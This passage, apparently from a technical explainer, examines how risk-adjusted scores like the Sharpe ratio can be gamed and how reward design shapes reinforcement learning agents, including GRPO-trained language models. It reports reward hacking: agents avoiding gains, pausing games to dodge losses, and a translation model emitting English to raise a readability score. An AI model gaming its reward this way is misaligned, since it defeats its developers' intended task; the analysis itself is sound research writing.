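reported Sharpe ratio = √k × true Sharpe ratio

Averaging over two months raises the ratio by 41%, and averaging over three months raises it by 73%.

Smoothing can turn a lucky spike into an excellent record. Suppose the spiky agent from the ten-episode example gets its 30 points in the first episode and is allowed to record them as 3 points per episode, while its other nine results stay the same.

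| | Steady agent | Spiky agent, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 18 | 20 |
| Worst episode | −1 | 0 |
| Maximum drawdown | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.22 | 1.41 |

The spiky agent now wins on every criterion, so any composite score that rewards these components would rank it first, whatever the weights.

Smoothing leaves traces in the returns, unlike selling crash insurance. Independent monthly returns have zero correlation from one month to the next, but if a fund reports three-month averages of them, the correlation is about 0.67. Yearly returns hardly change, because almost all of a year's gains and losses are still reported within that year. A Sharpe ratio that is much higher from monthly data than from yearly data, after adjusting for period length, is therefore a reason to look more closely.

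### A measure that uninformed trades can't improve

A penalty can't take more from managers than they have deposited, but a score has no such limit and can fall as far as the loss requires. In 2007, the four economists behind the Sharpe ratio study used this freedom in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. They showed that a measure which managers cannot manipulate exists under certain conditions, and that it resembles the average of a power utility function over the fund's returns. Utility here means how much an investor values an outcome. The measure is:

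Θ = 1 / [(1 − γ)Δt] × ln[ (1/T) Σ xₜ^(1−γ) ]

xₜ is the fund's growth in period t divided by that of a riskless investment, (1 + return) / (1 + riskless rate). Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ expresses how strongly investors dislike risk. If each period counts as one unit of time, Θ is the logarithm of the power mean from the previous section, with p = 1 − γ. At γ = 3, for example, p is −2, which places the score between the geometric mean and the minimum.

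Why can't a manager without information raise the expected average utility? Let b be the benchmark's growth and x the growth after some trade, both relative to the riskless investment, and let u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) be the utility. This curve becomes flatter as x increases, so it never rises above its tangent at b:

u(x) ≤ u(b) + u′(b)(x − b)

Averaging over all outcomes gives:

E[u(x)] ≤ E[u(b)] + E[u′(b)(x − b)]

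The last term is zero if market prices match the benchmark, meaning that the price of $1 in each outcome is proportional to the outcome's probability times u′(b). This is because x and b cost the same, so their difference is worth nothing at those prices. An uninformed trade can therefore lower the expected average utility but can't raise it. The last term can be positive for an informed manager, who knows probabilities that market prices don't reflect.

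The formula also removes the incentive to gamble after a bad start. It adds up the utility of each period separately, so earlier results don't change which trade is best now. Earlier results do affect the best trade under the Sharpe ratio, because each new return changes the average from which all deviations are measured.

In practice, the hardest condition to meet is setting the right γ, the level of risk aversion in the formula. In the model of share prices that Goetzmann and colleagues used in 2002, the γ that matches the benchmark is the benchmark's expected return above interest, divided by the variance of its returns. An index that earns 10 percentage points more than interest with a volatility of 20% gives γ = 0.10/0.20², or 2.5. If γ is too low, the investors in the formula fear crashes less than real investors do, and selling crash insurance raises the score again.

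Using the wrong benchmark can also reward a seller who has no skill. Suppose a seller with capital of 1,000 receives 2 for the insurance whose fair price is 1, and the score compares the seller's returns with cash. At γ = 3, the expected score is +0.08% per episode. The gain is real, but it is the market's usual payment for bearing risk and requires no skill.

For the opening bet, where the insurance sells at its fair price, the measure gives the right answer in the long run. Take an agent that starts every episode with 200, so that it gains 0.5% or loses 49.5%. With γ = 3, no interest and one episode as the unit of time, the scores are:

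| | Score per episode |
|---|---|
| Not betting | 0 |
| Betting, in the long run | −0.96% |
| 50 episodes with one loss | −2.4% |
| 50 episodes without a loss | +0.50% |

An agent that stakes its entire capital has a long-run score of minus infinity. But if it goes 50 episodes without a loss, it gets the same positive score as a riskless gain of 0.5% per episode. The two records are identical, so no formula that uses only the returns can distinguish them. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible records, including those with the loss, but an investor sees only one record.

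### A test that allows for losses not yet seen

A different approach is to ask how likely an unskilled manager would be to produce the record. Young and Foster (2011), in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, designed a test that assumes only that, without skill, the expected excess return is always zero, whatever has happened before. The returns don't have to follow a bell curve or have a constant spread, so option trades can't distort the result by changing the shape of the return distribution.

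The product of a fund's yearly factors, C, is the fund's value relative to the benchmark. Without skill, the expected value of C is at most 1. Since C can't be negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Otherwise its average would be above 1. The same limit applies to the highest value C reaches at any time, since a manager who stops betting as soon as C reaches 20 is still unskilled. The test therefore counts a record as evidence of skill at the 5% level only if the fund has at some point been worth at least 20 times the benchmark. In general, the p-value is 1 divided by the highest value of C.

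Ten years of 10% annual returns give C = 2.59 and a p-value of 0.386, which is the probability that the mimic can fake that record. At the same rate, C would take 32 years to reach 20. An agent that stakes its whole capital on the opening bet and wins 50 times has a C of 1.65 and a p-value of 0.605, which is also its chance of getting that far without a loss. It would need 299 wins in a row to pass.

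In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) developed a related test that first removes the part of the return explained by the overall market. They compared it with the usual t-test on the shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and on an invented fund. That fund held an index of large US companies and used options to raise its value by 2% every six months, with about a 2% chance of losing everything each time.

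| | t-statistic | p-value, t-test | p-value, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | 3.92 | 0.00005 | 0.013 |
| Invented fund | 17.05 | Below 0.00001 | 0.14 |

The evidence of skill looks far stronger for the invented fund than for Berkshire under the t-test, but weaker under the new test. The invented fund's boosts are so regular that anyone looking at its returns would also be suspicious. But Foster and colleagues show that a manager can spread the boosts out, adding about 0.33% a month with some random variation, so that the returns look like an ordinary bell curve. After 25 years, the t-test would indicate about 4% a year of skill at a very high level of confidence, while the new test would give a p-value of 0.37.

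Their test uses the final value of C instead of the highest, because the highest value can be gamed once the market's influence is removed. They describe a fund that doubled its exposure to the US market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bet against the market with the same leverage until 2010. The two halves cancel out over the whole period, so the fund appears unrelated to the market and its returns seem to come from skill. By mid-1968 its value had grown 226-fold, so a test based on the highest value would have given a manager with no skill a p-value of 0.0044.

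Such caution makes real skill harder to detect. Foster and colleagues reduce this problem by applying the test to a leveraged version of the fund, which reaches the required multiple sooner if the skill is real. When returns follow the standard model for share prices and the leverage is well chosen, there is less than a 30% chance that the test, run at the 1% significance level, misses skill that the best possible test would find. The leveraged version has to include the price of insurance against losing everything, since otherwise leverage would also multiply a mimic's fake gains. Options on Berkshire's shares provide that price for Berkshire. Opaque funds, where investors most need the test, usually have no such options, so the more powerful version is hardest to use on them.

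With leverage, Berkshire's p-value falls from 0.013 to about 0.00095. But Foster and colleagues chose Berkshire because of its famous record. If it was the best of 500 shares, correcting for selection multiplies the p-value by 500, to 0.475.

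## What do agents learn when a risk-adjusted score is their reward?

An AI agent could learn, without anyone intending it, the trades that unskilled managers use to fake a steady record. If its training data contain no crash, selling crash insurance raises its Sharpe ratio just as skill would. But experiments have so far more clearly documented other failures, in which agents turn down gains, fail to learn from their own successes or never finish the task.

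### Turning a ratio into a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning works best when a reward follows soon after each action. A Sharpe ratio for a whole year arrives only after the last trade and doesn't show which trades raised it. *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2024) describes this as the main obstacle to using the ratio as a reward. Dividing the ratio among the trades isn't simple either, because each return's effect depends on the average and spread of all the others.

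Moody and Saffell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, used an approximation called the differential Sharpe ratio. It estimates how much the latest return changes a running version of the ratio, which is calculated from two moving averages:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

Rₜ is the latest return, A tracks the average return and B the average squared return. The small number η sets how fast old returns fade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) sets it to about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so the running ratio is:

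Sₜ = Aₜ / √(Bₜ − Aₜ²)

When η is small, the ratio changes by about η times its derivative with respect to η, taken at η = 0. That derivative is the differential Sharpe ratio:

Dₜ = [Bₜ₋₁(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½Aₜ₋₁(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)] / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

The agent receives Dₜ as its reward after every step. Over an episode, these rewards add up to roughly the change in the running ratio divided by η, so an agent that maximises their sum also approximately maximises the final ratio.

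Because the formula subtracts a multiple of Rₜ², the reward for an agent with a positive average rises with the return only up to Rₜ = Bₜ₋₁/Aₜ₋₁ and then falls. The steady agent from the ten-episode example has an average gain of 1.8 and an average squared gain of 5.4, so its reward is highest when its next gain is 5.4/1.8 = 3.

| Next gain | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
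| Reward | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −1.5 | −206 |

A gain of 6 earns the same reward as no gain, and a gain of 30 is as bad as a loss of 24. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) calls this penalty on large gains counter-intuitive for most investors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also uses a version of the reward based on downside deviation, which removes the penalty.

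According to *Reinforcement Learning for Systematic FX Trading* (2021), Moody and his colleagues got more consistent results from maximising the differential ratio than from maximising profit. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared the differential ratio with a method that maximises the exact Sharpe ratio. The exact method did significantly better in the training years, but according to the paper, consistently better results are expected only once overfitting is solved, where an agent learns chance patterns in its training data. A more accurate reward can also make those patterns easier to learn.

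### Turning down gains

A variance penalty can make an agent turn down free money. Suppose X always pays 1, and Y pays 1 or 3 with equal probability. Y never pays less than X, but if the score is the mean minus 1.5 times the variance, X wins:

X: 1 − 1.5 × 0 = 1

Y: 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5

If Y paid 1 or 2 instead, it would score 1.125 and win. Raising Y's higher payment from 2 to 3 therefore makes the agent reject Y.

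*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example with two steps. The agent can leave at once with nothing, or stay and receive 0 or 1 at random. If it stays, it can then take one more point or decline it. An agent that stays can keep the variance at zero by taking the point after a 0 and declining it after a 1, so that its total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can keep the variance at zero only by leaving with nothing. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also note that after unexpectedly large early gains, an agent may seek losses to keep the variance small.

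Mannor and Tsitsiklis also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can reach a given mean without exceeding a given variance, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof uses a game that ends immediately with a total of zero half the time. Otherwise, the agent must choose at each of a series of steps whether to gain or lose an amount set for that step. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the agent has to split the amounts into two groups with equal sums, which is known to be a hard problem. The result concerns the worst case, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis offer algorithms that remain practical when the amounts are small whole numbers.

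Most training algorithms don't search for the best policy directly but improve the current one in small steps, which creates another problem. In an example from *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012), the agent can get a total of exactly 0 or exactly 2 without any variance, but any average in between requires random choices. Suppose training starts from the policy that always gets 0 and gradually raises the probability p of getting 2. With a variance penalty of 1.5, the score is:

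2p − 1.5 × 4p(1 − p)

This is 0 at the start and 2 at the end, but it is negative whenever p is between 0 and 2/3, so an algorithm that accepts only small improvements never leaves the starting point.

Variance also depends on the unit of measurement. If all payments in the first example were ten times smaller, Y would beat X, 0.185 to 0.1. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows a related weakness in a maze where each move costs 1 point. The shortest path crosses a square that gives −15, −1 or 13 points at random, with an average of −1. A slightly longer path avoids that square. When Luo and colleagues raised the reward for reaching the goal from 20 to 40, all four variance-based methods did worse, even though the variance of the longer path stayed at zero.

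One of these methods penalises variation between single steps instead of variation in the total. It replaces each reward r with:

r − λr² + 2λry

Here λ sets the size of the penalty and y is the agent's average reward per step. With λ = 0.1 and y = −1, the reward of 20 for reaching the goal becomes −24, while an ordinary move earns −0.9. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the same formula turned the large reward for landing into a penalty, and the agent failed to land.

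Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent outcomes:

Gini deviation = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|

Multiplying all outcomes by ten multiplies their variance by a hundred but their Gini deviation only by ten, so with the Gini deviation the choice of unit no longer affects the decision. Y has a mean of 2 and a Gini deviation of 0.5, so its mean minus 1.5 times its Gini deviation is 1.25, which is higher than X's score. In LunarLander, an agent trained with a Gini deviation penalty earned about as much as one trained without a risk penalty, and landed more often in the half of the area without random bonuses. The results are averages over ten seeds, but Luo and colleagues had modified the tasks to make risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise. Their method also needs several complete episodes for each update.

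The Gini deviation doesn't always stop an agent from turning down gains. If Y paid 3 only one time in ten and 1 otherwise, its mean would be 1.2 and its Gini deviation 0.18, so its score would be 0.93, again lower than X's. A penalty coefficient of 1 or less prevents this for any distribution, but a designer who wants a very cautious agent may choose a higher one.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

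CVaR, the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases, doesn't penalise large gains. A common way to train on it is to play a batch of episodes, keep the worst few per cent and update the policy using only those. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can discard the episodes the agent needs to learn from, a problem they call blindness to success.

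The main example is also a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path goes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. The long path avoids the guard. The short path has the higher average return, but in the worst 5% of trips the guard deducts about 76 points on average, so the long path has the better CVaR.

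Each update used the worst 20 of 400 episodes. At times, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these were among the worst 20. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the 20, and all had the same return, −32. The algorithm weights each episode by how far its return falls below the cutoff for the worst 5%. When all 20 returns were the same, every weight was zero and the policy didn't change.

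Larger batches don't help. Suppose the worst share β of episodes all have the same return, and β is larger than the share α used for training. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates, with N episodes in each, is at most:

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 25%, α = 5% and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million, and more episodes per update would lower it further.

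Their remedy, CeSoR, makes two changes. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, which it reaches after 80% of the updates. A sampler also makes difficult conditions more common, for example by having the guard appear more often and charge more, and the algorithm reweights those episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were used. With only the gradual narrowing, it learned the short path, because early training on all episodes favoured a high average. With only the harder conditions, it still never learned from its successes.

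In a driving simulation, where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse on that measure than training that ignored risk. In a third task, the CeSoR agent learned to run five servers and add more during peaks in demand, while the agent trained with standard CVaR kept eight running all the time.

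CeSoR requires control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides but historical market data don't. Designers also have to decide which conditions the sampler can vary. The sampler can't make a certain kind of crash more common if the simulator can't produce it.

### Avoiding losses by doing nothing

In the guarded maze, an agent that never reaches the target scores −32, while the short path averages below −60 in its worst 5% of cases. By CVaR, the agent's own measure, failing to reach the target is better than taking the short path, although the long path is better than both.

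The best-known example of this behaviour is a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. Murphy hadn't trained it on a risk-adjusted score, but pausing, like giving up in the maze, prevents a larger loss.

In trading, the equivalent is holding cash. An agent that has never traded has only zero returns, so its differential Sharpe ratio is zero divided by zero. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) notes that the formula gives continuous feedback only if the agent trades actively. Setting a minimum variance, as *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) does, avoids the division by zero and gives an agent that holds cash from the start a reward of zero at every step.

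The details of the formula then determine whether holding cash pays better than trading. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest return exceeds the average, the differential Sharpe ratio is equivalent to:

z − ½S(z² − 1)

For an agent whose ratio S stays the same, this averages zero, because z averages 0 and z² averages 1. The formula printed in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* leaves out the −1:

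z − ½Sz²

Once the moving averages have settled, an agent with a steady ratio of 0.1 per step would then receive an average reward of −0.05, less than an agent that holds cash. An agent with a steady ratio of −0.1, which loses money, would average +0.05. The omission may be a misprint, and the paper also subtracts a drawdown penalty that would reduce the losing agent's reward. But a small mistake like this can reward an agent more for doing nothing, or even for losing money, than for making a profit.

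### Composite trading rewards

Designers add components to keep an agent from exploiting any one of them, but each addition can cause new problems. The drawdown penalty in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* is proportional to the square of each increase in drawdown. A portfolio that falls by 10 percentage points in one step therefore receives ten times the total penalty of one that falls by 1 point in each of ten steps. Squaring the increases removes much of maximum drawdown's advantage in detecting slow losses.

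Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, combine four components:

reward = w₁R − w₂σ_d + w₃(μ − μ_b)/β + w₄(R − r)/β

R is the yearly return, σ_d is the downside deviation and r is the risk-free rate. The third component compares the portfolio's average return, μ, with a benchmark's, μ_b. The fourth is the Treynor ratio, which is like the Sharpe ratio but divides by β, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio that moves in step with the market has a β of 1.

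To choose the weights, Srivastava and colleagues trained agents with different combinations that each added up to 1, and compared their results on historical data. They don't report which weights they chose. They mention that users may want to rescale the components, and this matters a great deal, because the published formula mixes yearly and daily figures. Suppose a portfolio returns 20% in a year when the benchmark returns 10%, with a β of 1, a riskless rate of zero and a daily downside deviation of 1%. Before weighting, the components are:

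| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Yearly return | +0.20 |
| Downside deviation | −0.01 |
| Lead over the benchmark | +0.0004 |
| Treynor ratio | +0.20 |

With equal weights, the reward counts the return twice and almost ignores both the risk penalty and the benchmark.

Dividing by β also causes problems when β is zero or negative. Srivastava and colleagues assume that β is well above zero, typically between 0.3 and 3, but their agent can also hold cash or bet against shares. Cash has a β of zero, which makes two components undefined. A bet against the market usually has a negative β, and then a loss improves the Treynor ratio. At a β of −0.5, for example, a 10% loss adds 0.20 to the unweighted reward and a 10% gain subtracts 0.20.

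Srivastava and colleagues report good results but don't compare the agent with an otherwise identical one trained on return alone, so the results don't show that the composite reward helped. On Nvidia shares, the agent's profit peaked at 42% with a maximum drawdown of 8%, while strategies from a commercial trading platform peaked at 38% with drawdowns of up to 15%. On Broadcom shares, the agent earned 36.4% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04, but they compare this with the long-run average of the US market, not with simply holding Broadcom. They also don't report the number of seeds or how they separated training data from test data. If they chose the reward's weights on the same data that they report, luck in that choice also inflates the results.

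In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) trained seven versions of an agent to trade euros against US dollars, to test the effect of adding components to the reward. The first version was rewarded for profit alone, and the last used all eleven components. Profit after costs has a weight of 1. The other ten components cover factors such as drawdown, volatility, trading costs and frequent trading. Most of their weights are between 0.01 and 0.12, but a forced sale of the agent's positions has a weight of 2.

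| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 0.41 | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 41.2% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 43.2% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 24.6% | 7.7% |
| 7 (all components) | 0.77 | 57.1% | 2.3% |

Saidd concludes that additional penalties don't consistently improve performance and that the components interact. That may be true, but Saidd trained each version with only one seed and evaluated it on its training data. The differences in performance between versions, including the full reward's first place, could therefore be due to chance.

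The full version's Sharpe ratio, 0.765 before rounding, is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Saidd reports a yearly return of 14.8% and a volatility of 4.1% for the same agent, which implies a ratio of about 3.6. The same calculation closely reproduces the published ratios for simple strategies such as buying and holding, so the problem seems to affect only the trained agents.

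The paper also reports a Sharpe ratio higher than 0.765. An agent with the same reward but only three possible actions instead of ten had a ratio of 2.43 and a drawdown of 0.3%. It traded less than half as much and earned 33.2% instead of 57.1%. Which agent is better depends on how much return an investor would give up for a smoother record, which the Sharpe ratio doesn't measure.

Saidd set aside data from 2025 but didn't test any agent on them. Djomo Goïmba's 2026 study used unseen data, but it varied only the seed, not the reward. To find out whether a composite reward helps, researchers would have to train the same agent separately on profit alone and on the composite, with several seeds for each, and compare the results on a period not used in training.

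## When several rewards are added up, which one does a language model follow?

Developers also train language models on the sum of several rewards, such as one for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for brevity. Under a widely used training method, the model mostly follows the reward that varies most between its responses to the same prompt, even if all the rewards have the same coefficient.

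### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

The method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares a model's responses with one another in five steps:

1. The model writes several responses to one prompt, for example eight.
2. Each reward function scores every response, and the training program adds up the scores.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean total from each response's total.
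4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four translations of a sentence, and the developers want them to be both accurate and easy to read. (The standard deviations here have n − 1 in the denominator.)

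| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | −1.14 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.28 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The least accurate translation gets the highest advantage. Readability varies by 0.40 within the group and accuracy by only 0.12, so the translations rank in the same order by total score as by readability.

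### The reward with the largest spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each reward affects the advantage. Let R be the sum of all the rewards and σ its standard deviation. The covariance of one reward, Rᵢ, with the sum is its own variance plus its covariances with the other rewards:

cov(Rᵢ, R) = σᵢ² + Σ cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), over all j other than i

The advantage A is R minus its mean, divided by σ. Subtracting the mean leaves the covariance unchanged, and dividing by σ divides it by σ. Since A has a standard deviation of 1, dividing by σᵢ as well gives the correlation:

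corr(Rᵢ, A) = [σᵢ² + Σ cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)] / (σ σᵢ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is simply σᵢ/σ. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or 5.10, and the correlations with the advantage are:

1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98

Both rewards have a nominal weight of 1, but their effective weights, measured as in the earlier section on rankings, are 4% and 96%. The formula holds for very large groups, but in small groups the correlations vary from group to group.

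Conflict between the rewards makes this worse. If the correlation between these two rewards is below −0.2, the smaller one is negatively correlated with the advantage, so training tends to lower it rather than neglect it.

Dr. GRPO, a variant some developers use, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. This doesn't help, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the correlations.

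Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group first and then adds up the results:

advantage = Σ (Rᵢ − group mean of Rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of Rᵢ)

With K uncorrelated rewards, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. Changing a reward's unit no longer affects the advantage. In the example, the advantages of translations A to D become −0.15, 0.02, 0.36 and −0.23. Translation D drops from first place to last, and C, which is easy to read and still fairly accurate, comes first.

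Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a simple problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. It found good actions faster than GRPO in runs with five random seeds. But all three rewards favour the same actions on average, so this experiment mainly shows that a noisy reward can outweigh a precise one. Their translation experiments show what happens when two rewards conflict.

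### A translation model that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. They also measured how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's translations to the original model's, but did not use this measure in training.

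| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
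| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The change was largest in Llama, and GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO-trained Llama's translations better than the original Llama's only 35.6% of the time. In an example from Ichihara and colleagues, the GRPO-trained Llama gave a simplified English version of the sentence instead of a Japanese translation. This scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. The MO-GRPO model's translation was in Japanese and scored only 0.40.

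GRPO also achieved a higher sum than MO-GRPO with every model. It therefore maximised the total well, and the problem was adding two scores with such different spreads. For Llama, the spread of readability scores across the test sentences was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of accuracy scores, depending on the type of text. GRPO uses the spread between responses to one prompt, which can differ from the spread between sentences, but Ichihara and colleagues found that readability had the larger spread during training too.

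Sampling more responses made the problem worse for GRPO. When the group size for Sarashina increased from two to six, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64. MO-GRPO's scores hardly changed.

The results for translation into Chinese were similar. Llama's output was not in Chinese 14.7% of the time before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability reward. With the penalty, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Fixing the reward can therefore achieve most of what normalisation does, but only if the developers already know what is wrong with it.

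Normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated in advance, also prevented the problem, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Qwen's win rate after MO-GRPO was 88.8%, although its accuracy and readability scores had barely moved, so the judge, GPT-4o-mini, must have been responding to something that neither reward measured. No human readers checked its judgements. With a larger Qwen model, GRPO improved readability without any loss of accuracy. In a test with two opposing rewards, one that tended to favour long answers and one that kept them close to a reference length, MO-GRPO left both scores almost where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter, but it also means the training achieved little.

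### Different results with the same advantage

Researchers at NVIDIA found another problem with normalising the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses and two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. The first response earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.707. If it earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The advantages are the same in both cases:

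one reward earned: (1 − 0.5) / 0.707 = 0.707

both rewards earned: (2 − 1) / 1.414 = 0.707

The response that met both goals gets no more reinforcement than the one that met a single goal. If the program normalises each reward separately, meeting one goal gives 0.707 and meeting both gives 1.414.

The GDPO method begins with the same calculation as MO-GRPO. It then normalises the resulting advantages again across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as developers add more rewards. Without the second normalisation, training occasionally failed.

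Normalising the sum can also give two responses in the same group equal advantages even though they earned different rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves this in general. Suppose one of four responses earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and the last earns nothing. GRPO gives the first three responses an advantage of 0.50 each. Normalising each reward separately gives 0.63 to the response with the first reward and 0.37 to each of the two with the second, because a success counts for more when it is rarer within the group. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developers want. If they value both rewards equally, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

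Liu and colleagues also give an example in which they say GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but at equal weights it produces zeros, as GRPO does. One reward is (1, 1, 0) for three responses and the other is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. GDPO normalises the rewards to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

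A better argument for GDPO is that rewards can nearly cancel each other out. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes how opposing rewards can shrink the standard deviation of their sum almost to zero, which magnifies tiny differences. If the second response in that example earns 0.01 instead of 0 for the second reward, the totals are 1, 1.01 and 1. GRPO gives that response an advantage of 1.15, as if it were far better than the others. GDPO gives it an advantage of about 0.01 before the batch step.

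### How much GDPO improves the results

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, which requires a model to call external programs correctly and in a set format. They tested the trained models on a public benchmark and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
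| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures, but this experiment can't show that it did so by distinguishing more finely between responses. The reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so GDPO also removed a large difference in scale. The model trained without the division never learned the format, which would fit an explanation based on scale.

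In the maths experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each reward was either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in four, with one tie. GDPO's responses exceeded the length limit less often in all 15.

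The largest difference in accuracy was on AIME, a difficult maths competition, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model solved 29.8% of the problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO, so GDPO left its accuracy about the same. The share of responses that were too long fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

The programming results were similarly mixed. With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost equal pass rates, but GDPO still produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong responses on every benchmark. Their claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds better for the secondary goals than for accuracy.

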